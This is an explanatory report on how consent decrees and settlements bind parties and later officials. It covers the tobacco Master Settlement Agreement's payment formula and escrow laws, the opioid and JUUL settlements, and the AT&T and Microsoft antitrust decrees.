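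Two later cases favoured public officials who wanted to get out of decrees. In 1996 Texas signed a decree promising better health care for children on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Two years later the families returned to court because the state had not complied, and Texas replied that its constitutional immunity prevented a federal court from enforcing the decree (National Health Law Program, *Decision in Frew v. Hawkins*). The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Texas in 2004. But it added that a decree may improperly restrict future officials if it goes beyond what is reasonable and necessary to carry out federal law, and that judges should return control to the state promptly once the decree has met its aims.

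The Supreme Court went further in *Horne v. Flores* (2009), decided five to four. After a trial, a judge had ruled in 2000 that Arizona's funding for pupils learning English in the town of Nogales was arbitrary and broke federal law. Arizona later incurred more than $20m in fines for disobeying further orders. Some state officials supported the orders, but the schools superintendent and legislative leaders sought relief from them. The majority held that the lower courts had focused too much on funding and should have asked whether Arizona was now obeying the law by other means. It said that continuing to enforce an order is improper once a lasting remedy is in place.

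The judgment in *Horne* followed a trial, and Kelley, in *Saving 60(b)(5)* (2015), described lower courts as confused about whether *Horne*'s approach applies to consent decrees. Governments have benefited from the general trend. In 2022 a federal appeals court released the governor of Illinois from a fifty-year-old decree, according to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *Shakman v. Pritzker*. Companies can't expect the same help, because *Frew* and *Horne* rest on respect for elected officials and for the states.

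### The FTC's own route

Anyone bound by an FTC order can ask the Commission to reopen it. The FTC Act requires the Commission to do so if the requester shows that changes in law or fact require a different order. Otherwise, the Commission may still change the order if it thinks the public interest calls for it. The requester has the burden of proof. The public normally has 30 days to comment, and the Commission aims to decide within 120 days.

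The Commission can also start the process itself by ordering the company to show cause why the terms should not change. The company can contest the facts and, if it loses, go to a federal appeals court. There is no such contest when the Commission wants to relax an order, as it did in December 2025 when it set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. An FTC order depends more on politics than a court decree does, because the same body writes the order, judges requests to change it and can drop it after its membership changes.

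### Can officials bind their successors?

McConnell (1987), in *Why Hold Elections?*, attacked the whole practice on democratic grounds. He argued that officials who settle a suit against their own agency can use the decree to "block ordinary avenues of political change". An official may want a policy that the legislature will not fund or that the next administration would reverse. If a friendly plaintiff sues, the official can agree to terms well beyond what the law requires, and the policy becomes a court order that remains in force after the election. McConnell thought a president who did this violated the constitutional limit on presidential terms.

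The opinion in *Horne* quotes him, and what happened in Arizona fits part of his account. The state's lawyers never appealed the original orders, and the Court thought some officials had welcomed them as a way to get money they could not win through ordinary politics.

Senator Lamar Alexander gave another example at a 2005 hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *A Review of Federal Consent Decrees*. He described a 1996 decree that made the Los Angeles transit authority spend 47% of its budget on buses. He said the authority had to buy 582 of them in six years and that ridership rose by only 3%. He proposed a bill that would let state and local governments seek review of a decree after four years, or once the official who had signed it left office. The plaintiffs would then have to prove that a violation of federal law was continuing.

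Defenders of consent decrees argue that a government should keep its promises. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, described the issue in *Frew* as whether a court could hold Texas to a decree that the state had "freely negotiated and signed". In return for its promise, Texas had got an end to the families' lawsuit. At the hearing, Representative Howard Berman objected that Alexander's bill, which never became law, would let a new mayor reopen a decree at once, whether or not the city had fixed the problem, and make the plaintiffs prove their case again. He could not see why any plaintiff would then settle.

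Berman's point follows from arithmetic. A plaintiff who will settle for no less than $20m gains a great deal from a promise worth $5m a year for ten years. If the next officials can cancel the promise after four years, the plaintiff can count on $20m at most, and a trial starts to look as good as settling.

Brewer answered McConnell's constitutional claim in *The Attorney General's Settlement Authority and the Separation of Powers* (2020) by arguing that presidents constantly make decisions that outlast them, including pardons, appointments and agreements not to prosecute. Brewer also argued that letting each president undo everything would not treat them all equally. If one president protects a piece of land, and the next reverses that decision and allows a use that ruins it, a third who wants to protect it has no choice left.

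Brewer still conceded that the federal government can enter a settlement with little procedure and no set standard, but finds it much harder to get out of a decree. A 1997 settlement on the treatment of detained migrant children blocked plans of both the Obama and the first Trump administrations. Brewer proposed letting the government settle and then having courts review the resulting policy as they would any other agency action. *Consent of the Governed or Consent of the Government?* recommends an earlier check, in which judges approve a decree against a government only if the plaintiff has a valid claim and the law requires the relief.

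Both sides of this debate assume the government is the defendant. In most technology cases the government is the plaintiff and the defendant is an unelected company, so the democratic case for freeing the defendant from its promise largely disappears. The release is the part that binds later officials. An attorney general who takes office next year cannot sue over conduct that a predecessor released, even if new evidence shows that the harm was worse than anyone knew. The flexible test in *Rufo* probably won't help, because it covers orders that govern future conduct, and a release has already ended the claims.

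### Who can end a decree, and who cannot

The Boston jail case shows how much easier it is to change a decree when both sides agree. In 1985 the inmates, with the sheriff's support, asked for a larger building than the decree allowed, and the judge approved the change. When the sheriff alone asked for a change four years later, his request went to the Supreme Court.

When both parties want to end a decree, they file a joint request. The judge can refuse but rarely has a reason to, since neither side is defending the decree. In antitrust cases the Justice Department normally invites public comment first, though the comments aren't binding. If a plaintiff wants stricter terms and the company objects, the plaintiff has to meet much the same test of changed circumstances as a company that wants looser ones. A new attorney general can therefore weaken a predecessor's decree with the company's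 consent far more easily than strengthen it over the company's objection.

People outside a settlement have the least control over it, including those it protects. In *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court said that nonparties cannot enforce a consent decree, even if the parties intended it to benefit them. Courts also give agencies wide discretion over whether to enforce, so a parent who thinks a platform is ignoring a child safety term can complain to the attorney general but usually cannot force the office to act. Outsiders cannot petition the FTC to tighten an order under the procedure open to companies. They can still bring any legal claims of their own, but otherwise they have to persuade one of the signatories to act.

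## How payment terms tied states to cigarette sales: the 1998 tobacco settlement

Payments under the Master Settlement Agreement rise and fall with cigarette sales, so states that sued to reduce smoking lose money when people quit. The link to sales came from four earlier state settlements and a national plan that failed in Congress.

### Four state deals and a failed bill

Until the 1990s, plaintiffs who sued cigarette makers had little chance of winning. *The Tobacco Deal* (Bulow and Klemperer 1998) describes how the companies refused to settle and spent millions to win each case, which discouraged other plaintiffs from suing. The companies were repeat players in Galanter's sense.

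A paralegal, Merrell Williams, took more than 4,000 pages of confidential documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and in 1995 Stanton Glantz, a University of California professor, put them on the web. The documents indicated that the companies had hidden what they knew about the health effects of smoking. The states had also found a better claim than smokers had, because a jury could blame a smoker for smoking but could hardly blame a state that had paid for the smoker's treatment through Medicaid. Mississippi filed the first suit of this kind in 1994, according to Third Bit's *Taming Tobacco*.

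In June 1997 the largest tobacco companies, most state attorneys general and the plaintiffs' lawyers agreed on a national plan, the Tobacco Resolution. It would have raised cigarette prices across the industry and limited future lawsuits, so it needed an act of Congress. A Senate committee approved a bill based on the plan, sponsored by Senator John McCain. Anti-smoking groups, which had stayed out of the negotiations, lobbied to make the bill tougher. The companies responded with television advertisements attacking it as a huge tax increase, and the Senate killed it on 17 June 1998.

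By then Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had settled separately for a total of $40bn over 25 years. These deals copied the national plan by basing payments on the companies' sales in the whole country, rather than fixing a sum or charging for cigarettes sold in each state, so smokers in Kentucky helped to pay Texas. Bulow and Klemperer point out that every company raised its national prices on the days after the Texas and Minnesota settlements. A state that had not sued had a strong reason to join the next deal, because its residents were already helping to pay the states that had sued.

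### What 46 states gained and gave up

The remaining 46 states signed the settlement in November 1998. The companies promised $206bn over the first 25 years. They also agreed to stop using cartoons, billboards and branded merchandise to sell cigarettes, and to stop paying for product placement in films. They had to close the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying body, and two research organisations. They opened internal documents to the public and paid for a foundation to discourage young people from smoking.

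The states released their claims over past conduct and their future claims for the cost of illness caused by smoking. Individual smokers and the federal government kept their claims. The states also gave up some of what they had negotiated in the failed 1997 plan, which would have penalised the companies if youth smoking did not fall fast enough and set stricter limits on marketing.

### The payment formula

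The *Master Settlement Agreement* set a base payment of $4.5bn for 2000, rising in steps to $9bn a year from 2018. The original signatories split each payment according to their current shares of sales. A company that sells no cigarettes in one year owes nothing the next, regardless of its past conduct.

Several adjustments then change the base amount. The table shows three of them for a hypothetical year similar to 2025 and leaves out smaller ones, such as a reduction for the four states that settled earlier.

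| Step | Rule | Example | Payment to the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base amount | Set in the agreement | | $9bn |
| Inflation | Add 3% a year, or actual inflation if higher | 27 years at 3% | $20bn |
| Sales volume | Subtract 98% of the percentage fall in sales since 1997 | Sales down 70%, so a cut of 68.6% | $6.28bn |
| Share lost to non-signatories | Subtract 3% for each point of market share lost since 1997, ignoring the first two points | Share down from 99% to 88%, so nine points count and the cut is 27% | $4.58bn |

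The cut grows more slowly once it reaches 50%, and would reach 100% only if the signatories lost the whole market.

The example is close to the real payments. Colorado receives 1.37% of the national payment, which in the example would be $86m before the last step. Dohrman (2026), in *2026 Tobacco MSA Forecast*, a memo for Colorado's legislature, puts the actual 2025 figure at $83.2m. The memo also shows that falling sales now strongly affect payments. The original signatories sold over 10% fewer cigarettes in 2024, and Colorado's final payment fell from $83.0m to $77.0m, even though the inflation rule had raised the amount by at least 3%.

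Americans smoked about 24 billion packs a year in the late 1990s, so each pack the signatories sell in the example is worth about 60 cents to the states. The states lose more when a smoker switches to a non-signatory's brand than when one quits, because the switch also reduces the signatories' market share. Each additional point of share lost would cut the payment by $188m.

### Escrow laws

The last step in the table exists because the settlement gave companies that did not sign it a large advantage. Bulow and Klemperer estimate that such a company would have saved about 40 cents a pack on a product that cost about 20 cents to make. The signatories feared losing customers to cheap new brands, so they negotiated a discount on their payments if that happened.

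A state can avoid the cut by passing and diligently enforcing a law that removes the non-signatories' advantage. The agreement includes a model statute. Under these laws, a non-signatory must put money into an escrow account each April for every cigarette it sold in the state the year before, as security against future claims. The deposits were about as large per pack as the signatories' payments, but the signatories could deduct theirs from taxable profit. Bulow and Klemperer calculated that a non-signatory would have to raise its price by about 55 cents to cover a 35-cent deposit, and concluded that the purpose of the statute was to bankrupt non-signatories.

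A state that fails to enforce such a law bears the cuts that diligent states avoid as well as its own, and can lose its whole payment for the year. In the example, the national cut is $1.7bn. If only the states receiving 90% of the money enforce their laws, the remaining states face the full $1.7bn. Their payments total only $628m, so they receive nothing that year.

States had good reason to copy the model statute word for word. If a court struck it down, a state that had passed the exact text and defended it could lose at most 65% of its payment, a limit that did not protect a state that had written its own version. At a January hearing, the North Dakota Legislature (1999) heard that payments "could go down to zero" without the statute. By April 2000 more than half the states had passed it, and the rest followed.

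Small companies could avoid the escrow laws by joining the settlement. Those that joined early owed nothing on sales up to their 1998 market share, or 125% of their 1997 share if that was higher. This let Liggett, the fifth-largest company, sell about 400 million packs a year without owing anything. Philip Morris also paid Liggett $150m to sign, and another $150m for three brands that Bulow and Klemperer thought were worth about half that.

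### Withheld payments, bonds and a shared interest

Independent economists decide whether the settlement helped cause the signatory companies to lose market share, and arbitrators decide whether each state enforced its law. Dohrman reports that the companies have lost share in every year of the agreement. For years they put the disputed money into a special account during arbitration, and some states waited more than a decade for it.

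Many states eventually compromised and received between 54% and 75% of the disputed payments for 2004 to 2017. Colorado has settled every dispute up to 2027 by letting the companies keep a quarter of the possible cut to its payments, whether or not it enforced its law. That cost the state $6.1m in 2025. A group of states and companies signed the *2018 Through 2022 NPM Adjustments Settlement Agreement* (2020) partly to resolve disputes that had not yet arisen.

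Other states sold bonds against future payments to get their money sooner. The Tobacco Settlement Authority, which issues such bonds for Washington State, warns investors that repayment also depends on the tobacco industry's finances and on lawsuits challenging the agreement. A state that sells bonds passes some of the risk of falling sales to investors, but spends income that later governments would have had.

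The shift in the states' interests was clearest in 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12bn bond before it could appeal a verdict over "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, and more than thirty attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond.

The evidence is mixed on whether the money also made states less willing to discourage smoking. *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* (Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues, 2014) compared all the states in four years between 1999 and 2006, using an index of how hard each one worked to control tobacco. An extra $1 of settlement money per resident was associated with a drop of 0.316 in the index. The size of that drop is too large to take literally, since payments varied by far more than a few dollars and most states scored within a point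 or so of the average, but its direction is more believable.

*Cigarette Taxes and the Master Settlement Agreement* (Trogdon and Sloan, 2006) found that the litigation led states to raise their cigarette taxes, which rose by nearly 90% on average between 1998 and 2002. States would not have done this if protecting cigarette sales had been their main goal. A state gains more from a tax rise than it loses in settlement payments, because it keeps all the tax revenue but shares the loss in payments with the other states. The payment formula therefore did not stop states from taxing smokers, but it did give them a reason to protect the companies that signed the settlement from bankruptcy and cheaper competitors.

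The link between a state's income and cigarette sales looks locked in. Few public health officials would choose it if they were starting again, but a state that simply repealed its escrow law could lose its whole settlement payment.

### The antitrust case against the settlement

Bulow and Klemperer thought the deal was really a tax. A cigarette company that raises its price alone usually loses customers to its rivals, but if every company has to pay the same amount on each pack, they can all raise prices together. A 10% price rise reduces cigarette sales by only about 4%. The two economists estimated that the 1997 plan would have cost the companies about $1bn a year in profit while raising $13bn a year for governments. "Only consumers, in whose name many of the lawsuits were filed, lost out," they wrote. They judged the 1998 settlement "equally flawed".

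Bulow and Klemperer also objected that states had acquired the power to tax people outside their borders. The Texas legislature cannot tax cigarettes made in Virginia and sold in Kentucky, but the state's attorney general had achieved the same effect by negotiation. The plaintiffs' lawyers would receive higher payments for the first five years and then $500m a year indefinitely. Bulow and Klemperer suggested instead keeping the marketing limits and some real damages, and having the companies promise not to oppose a rise of up to 35 cents in each state's cigarette tax. State legislators would then have had to vote for the tax.

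Later research gives this some support. *Public Policy and Market Competition* models cigarette pricing after the settlement and cannot rule out collusion, though it falls well short of proving it. *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation* agrees that the payments worked like a tax and bypassed the usual procedures for enacting one, but finds no clear change in industry concentration.

Courts nevertheless left the settlement in place. In *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a wholesaler had described an illegal cartel but dismissed the case because antitrust law protects companies that petition or bargain with governments. In New York, an appeals court allowed cigarette importers to challenge the state's escrow laws in 2004, but they lost after a trial and again on appeal in 2010. Another appeals court rejected the argument that the Constitution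 required Congress to approve an agreement among so many states. Not all of these judges thought the arrangement was good for competition, but they held that the law gave challengers no way to undo it.

### Prices, smoking and profits

The companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack as soon as they signed. Cutler, Gruber and colleagues (2000), in *The Economic Impacts of the Tobacco Settlement*, predicted that smoking would eventually fall by 11% to 13%, mostly because of the higher price. Several of them had worked for Massachusetts as experts in its lawsuit. Their best guess was that longer lives would be worth about $60bn to that state by 2025, compared with $4bn in payments. The estimate depends heavily on their view that smokers do not fully weigh the harm to themselves. Even after cutting the health gains by 60% to allow for the opposite view, they found the benefits far exceeded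 the payments.

Actual results were broadly in line with the forecast. *The impact of the master settlement agreement on cigarette consumption* (Sloan and Trogdon, 2004) used a nationwide sample from 1990 to 2002 to estimate that by 2002 the settlements had reduced smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and over 65, and by 5% among those in between. Higher prices explained most of the change. An ordinary tax could also have produced this real health gain, though defenders of the settlement can reply that Congress had just refused to pass one.

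*Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry* (Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon, 2004) reports that $100 invested in tobacco companies at the start of 1999 had grown to $162 by the end of 2002, while $100 in the S&P 500 had shrunk to $73. Investors often prefer tobacco shares when stock markets fall, and markets were falling for much of this period. The average price of a pack rose by 73 cents between 1998 and 1999, although the settlements cost the companies only about 40 cents a pack. Higher state taxes may account for some of the gap. The companies' profits from US sales were above their earlier trend, but not significantly higher than the average for 1990 to 1998. The figures show that the settlement did the industry no serious harm, but not how the companies would have fared at trial.

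### Where the money went

The agreement did not require states to spend the payments on reducing smoking, and most have not. In fiscal year 2026 they will spend $728.6m on preventing tobacco use and helping smokers quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 3.4% of the $21.7bn they will collect from the settlements and tobacco taxes, and 22% of what the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends. Only Maine spends the recommended amount.

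The 3.4% figure makes the states' use of settlement money look worse than it is, because most of that $21.7bn is tax revenue. The settlements bring in about $7bn, and even if all the prevention money came from them, it would be only about a tenth of that amount.

Legislators choose how to spend the rest. Colorado's formula supports nurse visits to new mothers and a veterans' fund, among other programmes, but has no separate item for tobacco prevention. Michigan put three-quarters of its early payments into university scholarships. North Carolina used more than half of its first payments to help tobacco growers and communities that the settlement had hurt. Washington State did better at first, setting aside $100m of its first $320m for tobacco control, according to *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State* (Dilley, Rohde and colleagues, 2007).

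### Marketing bans, documents and the "truth" campaign

The economic evidence for the settlement's marketing bans is weaker than its supporters often suggest. PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, argues that the bans "bit hard and fast" while the money did little. But because billboards and transit advertising made up only 6.3% of the industry's marketing budget in 1996, and the companies could move that spending elsewhere, Cutler and colleagues assumed that the bans would have no effect on smoking. Total marketing spending rose from $7.4bn in 1998 to $11.4bn in 2001, with almost all of the increase going to coupons and other discounts.

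Bulow and Klemperer still thought the bans were worth having. The companies competed so hard for young smokers that they made little profit from winning them, and giving up youth marketing therefore cost them little. They agreed to drop Joe Camel, Camel's cartoon mascot, after the first day of the 1997 talks. The bans may also have helped in ways that are hard to measure, by making smoking less visible to children.

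The internal files from the lawsuits, which the companies had to publish, were probably more valuable. Researchers and lawyers have used the millions of pages ever since. A trial would have put some of these documents into evidence, but the settlement made far more of them easy to search. It thus did part of what Fiss wanted a public judgment to do.

The foundation, now called Truth Initiative, launched its "truth" advertising campaign in 2000. The advertisements accused the industry of dishonesty instead of telling teenagers not to smoke. In one, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent the number of people tobacco killed each day.

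Matthew Farrelly and colleagues published the main evaluation in 2005. Using annual surveys of about 50,000 school students, they compared areas with more and less television exposure to the campaign, controlling for cigarette prices and other factors. According to a summary on the government's evidence review site CrimeSolutions, smoking among these students fell by 7.3 percentage points between 1999 and 2002, to 18.0%. The researchers estimated that it would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, which therefore accounted for about 22% of the decline, or roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers. In a second study, Farrelly and colleagues followed 8,904 adolescents over several years and found that those with more exposure were less likely to start smoking.

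Exposure to the advertisements was not random, so other differences between areas could explain some of the effect. CrimeSolutions rates the campaign "promising" and advises caution. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* (Colston, Xie and colleagues, 2021) found no sign that exposure at 18 reduced the chance of starting to smoke one or two years later. The study covered older teenagers, many of whom grew up when young people had begun to watch less television. The two results are compatible if the campaign mainly affected younger teenagers, or if its effects faded. Florida had earlier run a state campaign of the same name. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use Following the Dismantling of an Antitobacco Media* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) found that smoking among Floridians aged 16 and over was rising a few years after that campaign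 ended.

The payment terms also weakened the national campaign by tying its main source of money to the market share of the companies it attacked. The agreement gave the foundation $1.45bn for public education from 1999 to 2003. After that, the signatory companies owed a further $300m a year only if they together held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market. Their share had already fallen below that level, so the payments never started.

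### Did the settlement delay federal regulation?

The 1998 agreement did nothing about cigarettes themselves, and Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate tobacco products until 2009. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Suits Could Reshape Industry, Not Just Profits* (2026) notes that a cigarette today is nearly identical to one sold in 1995.

The settlement arguably caused some of the delay in FDA regulation. Under the 1997 plan, the companies would have accepted FDA regulation, but once the states had their money, they had less reason to revive that part of the plan. The settlement also provided that if a federal law passed before 30 November 2002 made the companies pay the states, their settlement payments would drop by the same amount. This reduced what the states could gain from lobbying for a federal levy.

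The Senate had blocked the McCain tobacco bill five months before the settlement. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco under existing law, which left it to Congress to grant that authority. The settlement did not bind the federal government, which sued the companies in 1999 and won a racketeering judgment in 2006, relying heavily on the companies' own documents. The settlement limited the companies' lobbying against certain anti-smoking laws.

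The settlement probably did little to delay federal regulation and may have helped it slightly by exposing the documents. But it offered no substitute for that regulation during the eleven-year wait. Adult smoking fell from 23.2% in 2000 to 11.5% in 2021, according to *State and Sociodemographic Trends in US Cigarette Smoking With Future Projections*. It had been falling for decades before 1998, so only part of the decline can be credited to the settlement.

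### What the opioid and JUUL settlements changed

States negotiating with the opioid industry after 2017 had seen how legislators spent the tobacco money. Their 2022 agreement with the three largest drug distributors requires at least 85% of the money to go to opioid remediation, such as addiction treatment and overdose prevention. The definition of remediation is broad, and the rule does not generally stop a state from using the money to replace funds it was already spending on treatment. Critics can still judge a state's spending against the rule, a standard the tobacco agreement did not include.

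The payment formula also changed in the settlement with opioid distributors. The *Settlement Payment Schedule* (2022) lists 18 payments in dollars, starting at up to $793m, rising to more than $1.2bn for the eighth, ninth and tenth, and then falling. The amounts do not depend on how many opioids the distributors sell, and nothing is due after the 18th payment. A state can lose money if its cities and counties keep suing, because part of the total is an incentive for bringing them into the deal. In the National Opioid Settlement (2025) schedule for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners, the largest incentive at the first payment date is $269m, compared with a basic payment of $178m. The states therefore have an interest in ending local lawsuits, but not in the companies' sales.

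In 2022, the e-cigarette company JUUL agreed to pay more than thirty states nearly $440m over six to ten years. The settlement's marketing terms closely follow the 1998 list, banning cartoons, billboards, branded merchandise, sponsorship and free samples. They also cover newer methods. According to Vaping Post, JUUL may not pay influencers or show anyone under 35 in its marketing, and it may advertise only in outlets where at least 85% of the audience are adults. States again copied the conduct terms but did not link payments to sales.

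The JUUL settlement had no equivalent of the clause on non-signatories, because it covered only one company. That kept the states from gaining a stake in JUUL's market share, but it left rivals free to use the banned methods, and by 2022 many teenagers had moved to disposable brands. Meta's 2026 judgment with the states is meant to address this problem by making part of the payment depend on whether its competitors accept similar duties.

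## How decree wording shaped computing: AT&T and Microsoft

The antitrust decrees against AT&T and Microsoft shaped computing through terms on what each company could sell and what it had to share. Neither company paid the government under its decree, whereas the tobacco settlement shaped its industry mainly through payments. Both companies later fought over a few words in their decrees that had seemed minor when they signed.

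### The 1956 AT&T decree

In the 1940s AT&T ran more than four-fifths of American telephones. It bought most of its equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and its research arm, Bell Labs, invented the transistor in 1947. The Justice Department sued in January 1949, alleging that AT&T had shut other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market. The department wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which would then become three competing companies.

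The case never reached trial. The Defense Department depended on Bell Labs for weapons work and wanted the company left whole. According to a later congressional investigation, Attorney General Herbert Brownell advised AT&T's general counsel in 1953 to look for practices the company could give up without real injury to its business. In January 1956 the two sides agreed on a decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return AT&T accepted two main duties:

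- It had to license its existing patents, about 7,800 of them, to almost any company that asked, without royalties. It could charge reasonable royalties for later patents.
- It could not enter any business except regulated communications services, apart from government work and a few other exceptions. Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that the telephone companies used.

A House subcommittee led by Emanuel Celler criticised the deal in 1959 for abandoning the government's main aim. AT&T had given up little that it valued at the time, because it made its money from telephones and the computer industry was still small.

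### What the free patents did

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) used patent citations to measure the effect of the decree's patent provision. A patent lists earlier patents that bear on the invention, so the number of citations a patent later receives is a rough measure of how much other inventors built on it.

Citations to Bell's patents might have risen after 1956 for reasons unrelated to the decree, such as a general boom in electronics. The economists therefore matched each Bell patent with other companies' patents from the same year and field of technology that had received the same number of citations before the lawsuit began in 1949. The other companies' patents stayed under their usual terms, so a gap that opened between the two groups around 1956 was probably due to the decree.

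Watzinger and colleagues reported in a 2017 working paper that the decree raised follow-on innovation by 17% overall, with young and small companies accounting for most of the increase. For example, if 100 Bell patents and their matches each received 20 citations a year before the decree, and the matches still received 20 a year afterwards, a 17% increase would mean that the Bell patents received 23.4.

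The published study found a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications, even though the government had sued over telecommunications equipment. This is probably because the free patents did not give AT&T's rivals any customers. A company could now copy a Bell telephone switch, but AT&T, the largest buyer of switches, still owned Western Electric and had little reason to buy from anyone else. The government had asked for the sale of Western Electric to solve this problem.

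In other industries, AT&T was neither the main customer nor a competitor, and the decree prevented it from becoming one. A small electronics firm could build on a Bell patent without worrying that AT&T would enter its market. The duty to license patents and the ban on new businesses may therefore have reinforced each other, and the study cannot show how large the effect of free patents would have been without the ban.

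Citations also miss inventions that nobody patented, and AT&T had begun to share its most famous invention, the transistor, before the decree. From 1952 it licensed the transistor for an advance payment of $25,000 and ran symposia to teach licensees how to make it. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2022) found that this programme sharply increased the spread of transistor technology. The decree extended such licensing to other fields and lowered its price.

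### Keeping AT&T out of computing

The ban on new businesses became more important as computers spread. Bell Labs built computers for AT&T's own use, and its researchers Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie began writing the Unix operating system in 1969. AT&T's lawyers thought the decree prevented the company from selling Unix commercially. From the mid-1970s AT&T instead supplied universities with the source code, the human-readable form of the program, for a nominal fee and without technical support.

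Researchers and students had to fix problems themselves, and they shared their improvements. A version of Unix from the University of California, Berkeley, helped spread the internet's networking software. After AT&T became free to sell software in 1984, it charged more and enforced its rights more strictly. Programmers wrote free systems that worked like Unix, including Linux, which now runs most of the internet's servers.

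The decree was partly responsible for this. It removed AT&T's main reason to keep Unix expensive, but did not require the company to give universities the code. Nobody in 1956 could have planned the result. If the decree had allowed AT&T to sell software, Unix might have become an ordinary commercial product, or Bell Labs might have put more money into it.

The ban also caused trouble for regulators because it allowed AT&T to offer only services whose charges were "subject to public regulation". In 1980 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, decided to stop setting prices for telephones and for services that combined communication with computing. Read literally, the decree might then have forced AT&T out of those businesses, so the future of data services depended partly on what the parties had meant by "regulation". In 1981, 25 years after they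 signed the decree, a federal judge in New Jersey accepted the argument that services could remain subject to regulation even if the FCC chose not to set their prices.

By then AT&T wanted to be rid of the ban, but it was locked in.

### The 1982 decree and the 1996 Act

The government sued AT&T again in November 1974, accusing it of using its local telephone monopolies to block competitors in long-distance service and equipment. The trial before Judge Harold Greene in Washington began in 1981. After the government presented its evidence, Greene refused to dismiss the case and wrote that the evidence showed AT&T had broken the law in several ways over a long period. AT&T settled in January 1982.

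The new decree formally modified the 1956 decree but replaced its whole text. AT&T had to divest its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. It kept long-distance service, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and it could now enter computing. AT&T gave up about three-quarters of its assets to get out of the 1956 decree and to settle a lawsuit that it might have lost.

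AT&T's computers sold poorly. The company bought the computer maker NCR for about $7.5bn in 1991 and spun it off five years later. The 1956 ban may therefore have harmed the public less than AT&T supposed. But AT&T entered the market late, in 1984, so its failure does not show how it would have done in 1960.

The government had moved the ban on new businesses from AT&T to the regional companies, which could not sell long-distance service, make telephone equipment or provide information services, such as electronic databases. The reasoning was similar to that in 1956. A company with a local monopoly might use it to hurt rivals in a related market. Judge Greene spent more than a decade ruling on the regional companies' requests for exceptions. In 1991 he reluctantly lifted the ban on information services, after an appeals court told him to apply a more lenient test to requests the parties did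 not oppose.

Congress ended this arrangement with the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which made conduct the decree had covered subject to the Communications Act's rules instead. Greene formally closed the case that April.

The Act still borrowed heavily from the decree. A regional company could offer long-distance service to its own local customers only after meeting a 14-point checklist to show that it had opened its local network to competitors. The FCC gave its first approval, to Bell Atlantic in New York, in December 1999. The statute started from a ban that two parties had negotiated in 1982, and that ban lasted about twenty years in some states. In 2005 one of the regional companies, SBC, bought what remained of AT&T and took its name.

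The 1956 decree lasted 26 years because only AT&T and the government could easily reopen it, and the government had no reason to do so without getting something in return. Congress needed neither side's consent when it replaced the 1982 decree in 1996. A legislature can remove a decree's limits on future conduct on its own, which no company, later attorney general or outside group can do, but Congress took fourteen years to agree on a replacement.

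### "Integrated products": the 1995 Microsoft decree

By the early 1990s most personal computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, MS-DOS and Windows. Microsoft offered computer makers a discount if they paid it for every machine they shipped, including machines without Microsoft software. A maker that installed a rival's system on some of its computers would pay both companies for each of those machines. In July 1994 the Justice Department sued Microsoft over such licences and filed a proposed decree the same day. The decree took effect in August 1995, after the appeals court ruling that narrowed judges' power to reject such deals.

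The decree banned these licences and limited the length of contracts. It also banned tying, so Microsoft could not require a computer maker that wanted Windows to license another Microsoft product as well. European officials, who had negotiated alongside the Justice Department, wanted this term after a complaint from Novell, one of Microsoft's rivals. But the decree added that the term "shall not be construed to prohibit Microsoft from developing integrated products", without defining "integrated".

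Both sides were thinking of Windows 95, which was due to combine MS-DOS and Windows in one product. They had little reason to think about web browsers, because Netscape, which would soon dominate that market, did not release its first browser until late 1994.

In October 1997 the Justice Department asked Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson to hold Microsoft in contempt and fine it $1m a day. Microsoft would license Windows 95 to computer makers only if they also installed its browser, Internet Explorer. The department argued that the browser was a separate product, since Microsoft distributed and promoted it separately. Microsoft replied that Windows and Internet Explorer were an integrated product, regardless of how it distributed or promoted the browser.

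Jackson found the proviso ambiguous, so he refused to hold Microsoft in contempt. But in December he ordered the company to stop the practice while the case continued.

A three-judge appeals panel reversed that order in June 1998, holding that Jackson had issued it without proper notice and had probably misread the decree. The majority reasoned that the proviso had to permit Windows 95, because both parties agreed that it did. It defined an integrated product as one that combines functions in a way that offers advantages buyers could not get by combining the functions themselves. Under the majority's test, judges should ask only whether there was a "plausible claim that it brings some advantage", without weighing the advantages against the drawbacks. Microsoft could easily meet that test because other programs could use Internet Explorer's code to display web pages.

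Judge Patricia Wald, dissenting in part, would have required Microsoft to show more when a separate market for the second product already existed, as it did for browsers. The majority's reading of the proviso nearly nullified the ban, because a software company can nearly always name some advantage of combining two programs.

The majority's reading is still defensible as an interpretation of a contract. The panel had no findings about browsers or competition and was wary of letting judges design software, so it could only work out what the negotiators had probably agreed. The drafters were more at fault, because they had used a word with no settled meaning to govern a product that was changing every year.

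The Justice Department and twenty states had already filed a much broader lawsuit in May 1998. They accused Microsoft of breaking the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, by illegally protecting its Windows monopoly. This time the case went to trial. Jackson ruled against Microsoft and in June 2000 ordered it to split in two.

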